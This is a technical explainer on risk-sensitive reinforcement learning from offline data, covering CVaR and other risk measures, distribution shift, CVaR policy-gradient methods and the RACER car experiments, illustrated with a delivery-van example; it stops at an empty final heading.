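# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning from offline data

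## Returns, risk measures and sources of data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent looks for behaviour that collects the most reward on average. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning also considers how bad the bad outcomes are, which matters wherever one crash or one wrong dose outweighs many good runs. Most risk-sensitive algorithms learn by trial and error, so an agent may crash many times before it learns to avoid crashing. Offline reinforcement learning avoids these trials by training the agent on existing records, but the records may contain little information about the disasters the agent is supposed to avoid.

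### States, actions and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent finds itself in a state $s$ (for a self-driving delivery van, its position and speed and the traffic around it) and picks an action $a$, such as braking or turning. It then receives a reward $r$ and moves to a new state, with probabilities $T(s'|s,a)$ that depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for picking actions. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it:

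$$Z=\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The return $Z$ is random because the environment is random and the policy may be too. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected return, $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[Z]$. Suppose policy A sends a van down a fast road, where the return is 100 with probability 0.95 and −400 with probability 0.05, when the van crashes. Policy B takes a slow road and always returns 60. The ordinary objective selects A because its mean is 75, but an owner with a single van might well choose B to avoid the risk of a crash.

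Many algorithms use a value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The network that estimates it is called the critic. A distributional critic predicts the whole distribution of the return, not just its mean, so it can in principle distinguish A's gamble from a guaranteed return of 75.

### Where the data come from

In on-policy learning, the agent runs its current policy, uses the resulting trajectories for an update and then discards them. Policy-gradient methods work this way because their update is an average over the current policy's trajectories, and trajectories from earlier policies follow a different distribution. Reweighting old trajectories can correct for this, but each weight is a product of probability ratios, one per step. If two policies differ by a factor of 1.1 in the probability of each action taken,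 the weight can reach almost 14,000 after 100 steps.

Off-policy methods can learn from single transitions. Q-learning, the classic example, moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards the target $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, which is valid whichever policy chose $a$. The agent can therefore store its experience in a replay buffer and reuse it many times.

Off-policy algorithms often go on collecting data while they learn, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, so "off-policy" does not mean "without interaction". Their generic version of Q-learning alternates between gathering $S$ new transitions with the current policy and taking some number of gradient steps on the buffer. A van that learns this way and tries the fast road a thousand times will crash about fifty times. Reusing data may reduce the number of trips the van needs, but it still has to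 make some while it learns.

Offline learning is the case where $S=0$ and the buffer starts out full. The dataset comes from a behaviour policy, often unknown, and stays fixed throughout training. The learned policy is first run in the environment at deployment. Older papers call this "batch" or "fully off-policy" learning. It is appealing in medicine, for example, because hospitals already hold records of what physicians did and what followed, while Levine and colleagues regard treating patients with a half-trained policy as out of the question.

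Reinforcement learning sometimes works with data collection simply switched off. Levine and colleagues cite QT-Opt, a Q-learning system that learned robotic grasping from about 500,000 logged attempts, though further practice on the robot improved the policy considerably. In other cases, switching off data collection fails badly, for reasons covered in the discussion of distribution shift below.

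### Four ways to score a gamble

A risk measure $\rho$ turns the distribution of the return into one number. One example is value-at-risk, a quantile of the return. At level $\alpha$, it is the smallest $z$ for which the return is at most $z$ with probability at least $\alpha$. For policy A, value-at-risk at level 0.1 is 100 and does not reflect the crash, because the crash takes up only the bottom 5% of outcomes.

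Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) repairs this by averaging all the quantiles below the level:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F_Z^{-1}(u)\,du$$

Here $F_Z^{-1}(u)$ is the $u$-quantile. The worst tenth of A's outcomes is half crashes and half ordinary trips, so its CVaR at level 0.1 is $(-400+100)/2=-150$. B's CVaR is 60 at every level. Papers often write CVaR as $\mathbb{E}[Z\,|\,Z\le\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)]$, but as *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes, that version is for continuous distributions. For A at level 0.1, it gives 75 instead of $-150$. For any $\alpha$ of at least 0.05, A's CVaR is $100-25/\alpha$, so A has the higher CVaR only when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.625.

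Entropic risk keeps every outcome in play but weights them exponentially:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(Z)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta Z}\right]$$

At $\beta=0.01$, the exponential term in the expectation is $e^{4}\approx 54.6$ for the crash and $e^{-1}\approx 0.37$ for the good trip. The crash has a probability of one twentieth but supplies nearly nine tenths of the sum, and A scores about −112. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the measure approaches the mean, and A and B tie at roughly $\beta=0.0019$. The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling all of A's returns doubles its CVaR but lowers its entropic risk at $\beta=0.01$ from −112 to about −501.

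Spectral risk measures generalise CVaR. They take a weighted average of all the quantiles,

$$\mathrm{SRM}_\phi(Z)=\int_0^1 F_Z^{-1}(u)\,\phi(u)\,du,$$

where the weight function $\phi$ is non-negative, never increases with $u$ and integrates to 1. CVaR is the case in which $\phi$ equals $1/\alpha$ up to $\alpha$ and zero beyond. That zero has a cost, which Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, discuss under the name "blindness to success". Imagine a version of A that returns 1,000 instead of 100 in its best 90% of episodes. The mean leaps from 75 to 885 and the CVaR at level 0.1 stays at −150. A half-and-half mixture of mean and CVaR is also spectral, and it does register the change: the score goes from −37.5 to 367.5. Other spectra decline smoothly from the worst outcome to the best.

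The optimized certainty equivalent (OCE) is a different generalisation, built on a utility function $u$ that never decreases and is concave:

$$\mathrm{OCE}^u(Z)=\sup_{b}\left\{b+\mathbb{E}[u(Z-b)]\right\}$$

One can read this as setting aside a sure amount $b$ and valuing the remaining gamble $Z-b$ by its expected utility, with $b$ chosen to maximize the total. For CVaR the utility is $-\max(-t,0)/\alpha$, which subtracts $1/\alpha$ for each unit that $Z$ falls below $b$. For A with $\alpha=0.1$, the best choice is $b=100$. The crash, which has probability 0.05, is then 500 below $b$, so the mean shortfall is 25 and the score is $100-25/0.1=-150$, as before.

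Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, list the utilities that recover the common measures. Applied to the van, they give these scores:

| Measure | Utility $u(t)$ | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $t$ | 75 | 60 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.1$ | $-\max(-t,0)/\alpha$ | −150 | 60 |
| Entropic risk, $\beta=0.01$ | $(1-e^{-\beta t})/\beta$ | about −112 | 60 |
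| Mean minus $c$ times variance, $c=0.01$ | $t-ct^2$ up to $t=1/(2c)$, constant beyond | about −44 | 60 |

B's column is constant because the OCE of a guaranteed return is that return. CVaR is both a spectral measure and an OCE. Entropic risk is an OCE but not a spectral measure, because doubling the returns doubles every spectral measure but does not generally double entropic risk.

### CVaR as an average under a hostile reweighting

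CVaR has a second definition, its dual form, which explains much of its popularity:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}[\xi Z]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\xi\le\tfrac{1}{\alpha},\ \ \mathbb{E}[\xi]=1$$

An imaginary adversary wants the mean return to be as low as possible and may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $1/\alpha$, provided that the probabilities still add up to 1. At $\alpha=0.1$ the limit is a factor of ten. Under policy A, the adversary raises the probability of the crash from 0.05 to 0.5, which leaves 0.5 for the good trip, and the mean falls to $0.5\times(-400)+0.5\times100=-150$. At $\alpha=0.05$ the limit is twenty, so the adversary can make the crash certain and the mean falls to −400.

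So a CVaR of −150 also guarantees that A's true average is at least −150, provided the model of the road is wrong by no more than a factor of ten in the probability of any outcome. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this dual form as the basis of a method for training policies that withstand modelling errors. At any CVaR level, however, the guarantee doesn't cover outcomes to which the model gives probability zero, because the adversary can only multiply the model's probabilities.

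### Risk over many steps

So far the measure has applied to one number at the end of an episode. That is static risk, $\rho(Z)$. Dynamic risk applies the measure again at every step, to the reward plus the already risk-adjusted value of what follows:

$$\rho\big(r_0+\gamma\,\rho(r_1+\gamma\,\rho(r_2+\cdots))\big)$$

A dynamic risk measure can be far more cautious than a static one at the same level. Suppose a longer episode consists of three independent runs of policy A, without discounting. At level 0.1, the static CVaR is about −237, because the worst tenth of such episodes contains slightly more than one crash on average. The dynamic CVaR is −450, three times the single-run value of −150. In the dual form, the static adversary can multiply the probability of a whole episode by at most ten, whereas the dynamic adversary can multiply probabilities by up to ten in every run. The dynamic adversary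 can therefore raise the probability of three crashes in a row a thousandfold, from 0.000125 to 0.125.

Step-wise risk is what many practical algorithms use. In each state the agent takes the action whose remaining return scores best,

$$\arg\max_a\ \rho\big(Z^\pi(s,a)\big),$$

where $Z^\pi(s,a)$ is the random return from that point on under the current policy. With a distributional critic already in place this takes little more than swapping the mean for $\rho$. For a fixed policy, the step-wise score at the start of the episode equals the static one, −237 in the example. The difference comes later, when the agent applies the same level afresh to whatever is left: −300 before the second run and −150 before the third, regardless of how the earlier runs went. Moghimi and Ku warn that the resulting policy need not be optimal for either the static or the dynamic objective.

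The terms in the literature are easy to confuse. Moghimi and Ku call the step-wise version "iterative", while other papers usually use "iterated CVaR" for the dynamic version.

### Chance and ignorance

A's crashes are an example of aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the environment itself. Even someone who knew the exact crash probability would not know whether the next trip would end in a crash. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the environment, and more data reduce it.

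If a dataset contains twenty logged trips on the fast road, the chance that none of them includes a crash is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. In that case, A appears to return 100 every time. An algorithm that fits the return distribution to those records and computes its CVaR also gets 100, because it estimates the probability of a crash as zero. With a hundred logged trips, the chance of seeing no crashes drops to about 0.6%. The extra trips reduce uncertainty about how dangerous the road is, but they don't make it any safer.

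CVaR computed from a fitted distribution guards against the randomness observed in the data. It does not by itself guard against uncertainty about what the data don't cover, and an offline agent can't collect more data to reduce that uncertainty. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) starts from the view that a risk-averse policy should avoid the risk of a poor outcome from either source. That aim seems right, but the two sources need different evidence. Randomness is estimated from repeated outcomes of the same action, while uncertainty requires some estimate of how much the data cover.

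### Distribution shift

The dataset reflects what the behaviour policy did, but the learned policy will act differently. Distribution shift is the gap between the states and actions in the data and those the learned policy would produce. It causes problems both during training and after deployment.

After deployment, a policy may reach states unlike those in the records. Levine and colleagues illustrate the problem with a result from imitation learning, an easier setting because the records give the correct action for every state. Suppose a policy trained to copy those actions errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of states like the recorded ones. One error can take the van to a state the records don't cover, where the error rate $\varepsilon$ no longer applies and the policy may keep making mistakes until the episode ends. Over $H$ steps, the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes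 grows as $H^2\varepsilon$. If the learner can drive by its own policy and receive the correct actions for the states it reaches, the bound grows only as $H\varepsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, those terms are 10 and 0.1.

During training, the critic has to estimate the value of actions that may not appear in the dataset. Its target is $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$, where $s'$ comes from the dataset but $a'$ is the action that the new policy would take there. Some of the estimates for unseen actions are too high, and a policy that picks the highest value will choose those actions. Each bad estimate then enters the target for the step before, and from there the targets of earlier steps. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) describes this bootstrapping error as the biggest challenge in the offline setting.

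Suppose that the van's records contain only slow-road trips. The critic's value for the slow road is an accurate 60. Its value for the fast road is extrapolated, say 90, but the true mean is 75 and the CVaR at level 0.1 is −150. The policy therefore switches to the fast road. If the van were still driving, its fast-road trips would enter the buffer, the crashes among them would count as −400, and the estimate would fall towards the true value. Offline, no record begins with the choice of the fast road, so no training target corrects the estimate of 90, even with longer training or a million more slow-road trips.

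In ordinary off-policy learning, the replay buffer limits the mismatch between the data and the current policy. *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the buffer holds data from a mixture of the agent's own recent policies, so its contents change with the current policy, though with some lag. An offline dataset is fixed, so the mismatch can grow without limit as the policy changes.

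Levine and colleagues show this effect by reproducing a 2019 experimental result by Kumar and co-workers, who trained a standard actor-critic algorithm (one that learns a policy and a critic together) on fixed data from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The policy's actual return rose at first, then fell sharply with further training. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, which suggests that the cause was the unfamiliar actions rather than overfitting.

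Offline methods handle actions with little or no data in two main ways. Some keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, so that the critic rarely has to estimate the value of an action it has no data on. Others use pessimism, lowering the value estimates where data are thin. Staying close is simpler, but the result then depends on the behaviour policy, and Levine and colleagues caution that every policy near it may be much worse than the best one the data could support.

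## Learning CVaR from the agent's own episodes

The most direct way to train an agent for CVaR is to let it run a batch of episodes, pick out the worst and make the actions in them less likely. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) shows how to weight those episodes so that the update follows the gradient of the CVaR. This method, the CVaR policy gradient, is simple and has a convergence proof, but it discards most of the agent's experience, and in some environments the agent stops learning.

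### Deriving the estimator

Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the policy, $f(z;\theta)$ the probability density of the return and $\nu$ its $\alpha$-quantile. For a continuous return, CVaR is the average over the tail below $\nu$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{-\infty}^{\nu} z\,f(z;\theta)\,dz$$

A small change in $\theta$ affects this average in two ways. It changes how likely each return in the tail is, and it moves the boundary $\nu$:

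$$\nabla\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\int_{-\infty}^{\nu} z\,\nabla f\,dz+\nu f(\nu)\nabla\nu\right]$$

The awkward term is $\nabla\nu$, since the agent has no direct way to measure how the quantile responds to its parameters. But the tail holds probability $\alpha$ whatever $\theta$ is, so the derivative of that probability is zero:

$$0=\int_{-\infty}^{\nu}\nabla f\,dz+f(\nu)\nabla\nu$$

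Using this to eliminate $\nabla\nu$, and writing $\nabla f$ as $f\,\nabla\log f$, turns the gradient into an average that sampling can estimate:

$$\nabla\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\mathbb{E}\left[(Z-\nu)\,\nabla\log f(Z;\theta)\,\middle|\,Z\le\nu\right]$$

In practice the density of the return is intractable, so Tamar and colleagues prove a version for whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, and only the policy's part depends on $\theta$. The gradient of its logarithm is therefore $\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$, known as the score function, and the agent can compute it without knowing how the environment works. One update goes as follows:

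1. Run $N$ episodes with the current policy.
2. Sort their returns and take the one in position $\alpha N$ from the bottom as the estimated quantile $\hat\nu$.
3. Keep the episodes at or below $\hat\nu$ and compute

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le\hat\nu}(R_i-\hat\nu)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}|s_{i,t})$$

4. Move $\theta$ a small step in the direction of $\hat g$ and start again.

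The weight $R_i-\hat\nu$ is never positive, so the update lowers the probability of each kept episode's actions in proportion to how far its return falls below the quantile. Other actions become more likely only as a result of this decrease.

Suppose the van picks the fast road with probability $p=0.5$, and $\alpha=0.1$. A typical batch of 1,000 trips contains 25 crashes, 500 slow trips and 475 good fast trips. The hundredth-lowest return is 60, so each crash has a shortfall of 460 and the slow trips have none. The score of choosing the fast road is $1/p=2$, which gives a gradient of $25\times(-460)\times2/100=-230$. This matches the true gradient, because near this policy the CVaR is exactly $60-230p$.

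Subtracting the estimated quantile $\hat\nu$ is essential. Subtracting a constant from the returns doesn't change the expected value of an ordinary policy gradient, but it does when the gradient is computed from only the worst episodes. Tamar and colleagues give an example in which the return is normally distributed with mean $\theta$ and variance 1, and $\alpha=0.5$. Raising $\theta$ by one raises the CVaR by one, so the true gradient is always 1. Without the subtraction, the estimate averages about $1-0.8\theta$. At $\theta=2$ that is −0.6, so the update makes the policy worse.

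Even the correct estimator is somewhat biased, because it uses a quantile estimated from a sample, which is itself biased. The bias shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. Tamar and colleagues prove that the method converges to a local optimum if the return is continuous, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and the batches slowly grow.

### Why every update needs new episodes

The expectation and the quantile in the formula are both over episodes of the current policy. Suppose an update lowers $p$ from 0.5 to 0.25 and the van reuses its 1,000 old trips. The score of the fast road is now 4, so the estimate is −460. This is twice the true gradient, because the old batch contains twice as many crashes as the new policy would cause.

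Reweighting the trips by the ratio of new to old probabilities would fix this, and it is easy when each trip involves a single choice of road. But over a long episode the ratios multiply into the enormous weights described earlier, and the agent also needs these weights to re-estimate the quantile. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, makes several passes over one batch and clips the ratios to keep the update small, but then it too collects a new batch.

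### Fifty episodes out of a thousand

Tamar and colleagues tested their method on Tetris with 1,000 games per update and $\alpha=0.05$. Each gradient therefore uses only the lowest-scoring 50 or so games, and the algorithm discards the rest. Getting 1,000 games into the tail would take 20,000 games per update, or 100,000 at $\alpha=0.01$.

Averaging over so few episodes makes the gradient noisy. The standard error of an average falls with the square root of the number of terms, so it is about 4.5 times as large with 50 terms as with 1,000, if the terms vary equally. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the same effective sample size, the tail fraction times $N$, for algorithms that use CVaR as a constraint. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) found direct updates from sampled gradients so fragile that it used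 PPO instead.

Experiments with Tetris showed that the method can work. The modified game paid 1, 4, 8 and 16 points for clearing one to four lines at once, which rewards a player for building deep wells and waiting for the right piece. The CVaR policy avoided deep wells, and it had a lower average score but a better tail than an ordinary policy gradient. In a harder test with $\alpha=0.01$ and 200 games per update, only two games per update fell in the tail. Importance sampling more than doubled the speed of convergence. It simulates a modified game where bad outcomes are more common, then reweights the results to correct for the change. This requires a simulator with adjustable transition probabilities.

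### Blindness to success

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) coined the term "blindness to success" and showed that it can halt training.

The van gets stuck this way at $\alpha=0.01$. If it picks roads at random, 2.5% of its trips end in a crash, so the worst 1% all return −400. These returns all equal the quantile, so every shortfall is zero and the gradient is zero too. Half of the trips take the safe, slow road and return 60, but none of them enters the tail. The CVaR is −400 for every $p$ above 0.2, so no small change to the policy improves it. A batch of 1,000 trips gives a non-zero gradient only if it contains fewer than ten crashes, which happens in about one in 5,000 batches.

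Greenberg and colleagues call this a tail barrier: the worst fraction $\beta$ of episodes all have the same return, and $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$. They prove that the probability of escaping it within $n$ updates is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

For a million updates of 400 episodes each, with $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.25$, the bound is below one in ten million. Only a sampling error in the quantile can restart the learning, so larger batches make the bound even smaller.

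The paper's main example is the Guarded Maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short path takes an average of 32 points from an agent that passes. The short path has a higher mean return than the long path but a lower CVaR. With $\alpha=0.05$, the agent trained by CVaR policy gradient took the long path in up to half of its training episodes, but none of these were among the worst 5%. In most updates, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in any of the worst episodes. These episodes all returned exactly −32, so the gradient was zero.

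Tamar and colleagues thought discrete returns unimportant in practice, because Tetris scores are discrete and training went well. However, their runs started from a policy already partly trained by ordinary policy gradient, so the worst games probably already differed in score. The same warm start does not help the maze agent, because ordinary training teaches it the short path. They also suggest adding a little smooth noise to the return. This satisfies the theorem's conditions, but the shortfalls within a flat tail are then only as large as the noise.

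### Easing into risk aversion

CeSoR, the remedy proposed by Greenberg and colleagues, has two parts. The first is a soft risk level that starts at 1, where the agent learns from every episode, and falls linearly to $\alpha$ over the first 80% of training. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, the agent still learns from the worst 41% of episodes halfway through training. This lets it learn from successful episodes while its policy is poor.

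On its own, the soft risk level makes the agent less risk-averse for most of training. The other part of CeSoR, a sampler, compensates by continually shifting the distribution of conditions, such as the guard's toll, towards those in which the agent has recently done worst. The sampler supplies 80% of each batch and the original environment supplies the rest. The algorithm then weights each episode by how likely its conditions were originally, relative to how likely they are under the sampler. If the sampler matched the tail exactly, the gradient's variance would fall to at most $\alpha$ times its former value, which would make up for the loss of data.

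The maze agent learned the long path only when the algorithm used both the soft risk level and the sampler. With the soft risk level alone it learned the short path, and with the sampler alone it still overlooked the long one.

In a driving game at $\alpha=0.01$, the agent had to follow an erratic car that made an emergency stop in 0.2% of its decisions. CeSoR cut the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines, and its agent avoided the rare collisions that the risk-neutral agent had. The plain CVaR policy gradient did worse than the risk-neutral agent even on CVaR. In a third task, allocating servers to user requests, the plain method kept eight servers running at all times, while CeSoR's agent kept five and added more at peaks.

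All this requires a sampler that can set the conditions. In the maze it set the guard's frequency and toll, and in the driving game it set how often the leading car braked. Outside a simulator, only some conditions can be controlled. A van operator can schedule more trips at rush hour but can't control how often tyres burst. Someone also has to decide in advance which conditions to vary and which family of distributions to use.

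### Capping returns instead of discarding episodes

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) needs no such control. It keeps every episode and replaces its return $R$ with $\min(R,C)$. If the cap $C$ equals the $\alpha$-quantile of the CVaR-optimal policy's returns, any policy that maximises the mean capped return also maximises CVaR. The proof splits the capped mean into the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, which contributes at most $\alpha$ times the best possible CVaR, and the rest, which contributes at most $(1-\alpha)C$. The CVaR-optimal policy reaches both limits, so any other maximiser must reach them too.

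For the van at $\alpha=0.1$, the best policy is the slow road and the cap is 60. A fast trip without a crash counts as 60, the same as a slow trip, while a crash still counts as −400. The fast road therefore averages 37, compared with 60 for the slow road. The cap need not be exact, because the slow road has the higher average until the cap passes about 84.

Nobody knows the right cap in advance, so after each update the algorithm moves $C$ slightly towards the latest batch's quantile, but never below a chosen floor. The floor guards against flat tails, and a natural choice for it is the CVaR of a policy that does nothing, or a slightly higher value. The algorithm also splits the capped return into per-step rewards so that standard PPO can train the policy.

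Mead and colleagues compared return capping with the plain CVaR policy gradient and with CVaR-PPO, their version of PPO that trains only on the worst episodes. In a harder version of the Guarded Maze at $\alpha=0.05$, all six return-capping runs found the safe path. CVaR-PPO found it in two of six runs, learned the short path in one and never reached the target in three. The plain method failed in all six. In a maze with discrete positions, at $\alpha=0.2$, CVaR-PPO also found the safe path, but return capping needed about half as many steps. On a road-navigation task the two performed similarly, except that two of eight CVaR-PPO runs never learned to reach the goal.

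The floor is the method's main weakness. In both mazes, setting it to the theoretically correct cap gave the worst results, because the agent settled on the short path before it found the long one. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the do-nothing floor did not work reliably. Mead and colleagues instead used the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy, which took an extra 400,000 steps to train.

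### Other ways to use every episode

*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) introduced MIX, which combines a risk-averse policy with a risk-neutral one that can learn from stored data. MIX helps most when the two policies would choose the same actions in most states. In the Lunar Lander test of Mead and colleagues, the two policies would land in different places, and MIX ended up with the risk-neutral policy. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) returns to gradually tightening the tail level, for problems where the only decision is when to stop. A critic can also learn the whole return distribution, as in the offline algorithm O-RAAC.

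*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a second gradient, for the quantiles below $\alpha$. CVaR is the average of these quantiles, so the objective is unchanged. A recursive equation relates the quantiles at one step to those at the next, so a critic can learn them from every transition, including those in successful episodes. An action then gets credit when its outcome exceeds the predicted quantile and blame when it falls short.

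They used batches of only 20 episodes, so the plain CVaR gradient used only two to four episodes per update. Over ten runs per task, their method learned the safe path in a maze quickly and reliably. The plain gradient failed there, and return capping earned high returns but did not always choose the safe path. In Lunar Lander, only their method's agent came close to always landing on the safe side.

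These comparisons probably make the new method look somewhat better than it is. In the maze, Luo and Delage gave return capping the theoretically correct cap, which Mead and colleagues had found to work worst in mazes. In Lunar Lander, Luo and Delage added zero-mean noise to the risky side. Mead and colleagues had objected to that design because landing on the safe side can then also be best for the mean, and had added a 70-point bonus to the risky side so that the mean and CVaR would conflict. No one has yet proved that the quantile updates converge, although gradually reducing their weight to zero would restore the plain method's guarantees.

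Return capping and quantile gradients learn more from each episode, but the current policy still has to generate the episodes. The return-capping runs on Lunar Lander took 150 updates of 10,000 steps each, so a policy still in training flew the spacecraft for 1.5 million steps. This was harmless only because the spacecraft was simulated.

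## Harm during early training

On a real vehicle, 1.5 million steps of practice would include crashes. A risk-averse objective does not prevent them, because it describes the policy that training should end with, and the agent runs many worse policies before reaching it. This is a reason to learn from existing records instead, though a weaker one if practice can be made safe in some other way.

### The argument from early training

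To compare policies by their CVaR, an agent needs estimates of how likely the worst outcomes are and how bad they are. It has neither estimate at the start of training. If experience is its only source of information, it has to get them by running policies that sometimes fail, and an untrained policy is likely to fail often.

Suppose an agent fails in 1% of episodes. To estimate that probability with a relative error of about 10%, it needs about 100 real failures, which take about 10,000 episodes to collect. The number of failures needed for that precision hardly depends on how rare they are. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the agent needs about 100,000 episodes but still has to fail about 100 times.

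On-policy learning makes this worse, because the van's 25 or so crashes per batch of 1,000 trips serve for only one update.

Armengol Urpí and colleagues identify the harm from early exploration as the obstacle to using reinforcement learning where the stakes are high. *One Risk to Rule Them All* also cites the danger and expense of random exploration as motivation. Both works propose offline learning as the solution.

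An agent may be able to learn about a type of failure before experiencing it, which the argument does not take into account. A spill at low speed may teach it something about rollovers at high speed, and a simulator, a safety rule or old records can supply information in advance.

### RACER: learning to drive fast with fewer crashes

In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car to drive fast over rough ground. The car learned outdoors and was rewarded for its speed towards the next checkpoint. Their algorithm, also called RACER, applies risk aversion to uncertainty from the agent's lack of knowledge as well as from chance, so the risk aversion affects behaviour from the start of training.

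RACER's critic is an ensemble of separately trained networks that each predict the whole distribution of the return. Their predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce. RACER pools the predictions into one distribution, and the policy learns to choose actions for which this distribution has a high CVaR.

Suppose five such critics assess the van's fast road. Four predict a certain return of 100, and the fifth predicts a 30% chance of a crash. The pooled distribution has a 6% chance of a crash and a mean of 70, so a risk-neutral agent would prefer the fast road to the slow road's 60. At level 0.1 the pooled CVaR is −200, and RACER would avoid the fast road. Averaging the five critics' separate CVaRs would be less cautious, giving 0. Stachowicz and Levine prove that the pooled CVaR is never higher than this average. The pooled CVaR would also be −200 if all five critics agreed on a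 6% chance of a crash, so RACER treats disagreement between critics the same as randomness in the road.

Networks can also make similar predictions by chance for actions that were not in their training data. RACER therefore adds a term to the critic's training that widens the spread of predicted returns for actions outside the current limits and narrows it for actions within them.

The limits themselves are the other main safeguard. The car starts with a low maximum speed, and the algorithm raises it only while doing so improves the CVaR. If the policy requests speed $a$ and the limits are $v^-$ and $v^+$, the motor receives

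$$\eta\tanh\left(\frac{a-\mu}{\eta}\right)+\mu,\qquad \mu=\frac{v^-+v^+}{2},\quad \eta=\frac{v^+-v^-}{2}$$

With limits of 0 and 2 metres per second, a requested speed of 1 passes unchanged and a requested speed of 4 is reduced to 1.995. The limiting function is smooth, so the algorithm can adjust the limit by gradient steps, just as it adjusts the policy. The design relies on knowing in advance that slow driving is fairly safe.

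In the real-world test, Stachowicz and Levine compared RACER with FastRLAP, an earlier system that uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm, for the same task. The SAC car crashed or rolled over four times during training, twice at more than 2 metres per second. The RACER car failed twice, both times at lower speeds. It also ended up faster, at 3.32 metres per second against 2.92. Stachowicz and Levine write that RACER cut failures by more than half, but their table shows a reduction of exactly half. With only six failures in total, chance could explain the difference. If the two methods were equally prone to failure, SAC would have at least four of the six failures about a third of the time.

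The simulated tests give firmer evidence. Each method drove for 250,000 steps in each of five runs, and Stachowicz and Levine counted the rollovers:

| Method | Rollovers, flat ground | Final speed (m/s) | Rollovers, bumpy ground | Final speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (on-policy) | 2,750 | 2.55 | about 16,000 | 1.79 |
| SAC (off-policy) | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| SAC with a penalty for failure | 273 | 5.93 | 315 | 4.24 |
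| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER without adaptive limits | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

On flat ground, PPO rolled the car nearly ten times as often as SAC, partly because it learned so slowly that it was still driving badly at the end. But reusing old data did not make SAC safe. RACER, which also stores its experience and takes many gradient steps for each step of driving, still caused 69 rollovers. The danger comes from interacting with the environment, and on-policy updates add to it by requiring more interaction.

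RACER shows that risk aversion can reduce failures during training as well as afterwards. Risk aversion also improved the final policy. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that frequent crashes produce outliers that distort the critic's estimates, so avoiding crashes helps the critic learn. Sixty-nine rollovers may be acceptable for a toy car, but not for a full-size vehicle. Stachowicz and Levine say that full-size autonomous cars would need a safety guarantee, which they do not claim to provide.

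### When caution stops exploration

Risk aversion early in training can also prevent the agent from learning what is safe. Suppose the fast road is harmless and the one pessimistic critic is wrong. RACER's policy avoids the road, so the agent never makes the trips that would correct that critic, whereas a risk-neutral agent would try the road and learn that it is safe.

In Stachowicz and Levine's simulated driving tests, a policy trained on the worst 10% of predicted outcomes drove faster than a risk-neutral one and failed far less often. Speed fell sharply when they used only the worst 5% or less.

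A similar failure occurs in a betting game used by Mead and colleagues, which involves no physical danger. The agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Staking an eighth of its tokens on each bet would give it a CVaR of about 1.2 tokens at level 0.2, without discounting. The agent trained with the CVaR policy gradient instead learned to bet nothing, probably because of blindness to success, and its CVaR was about zero.

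Greenberg and colleagues address this with a soft risk level, which starts risk-neutral. They also report that distributional methods have similar difficulties. But starting risk-neutral makes the agent least cautious when it knows least. That is acceptable in a simulator, where failures do no damage, but a real machine is better suited to the approach in RACER, which starts cautiously and then loosens its limits.

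### Moving the failures into a simulator

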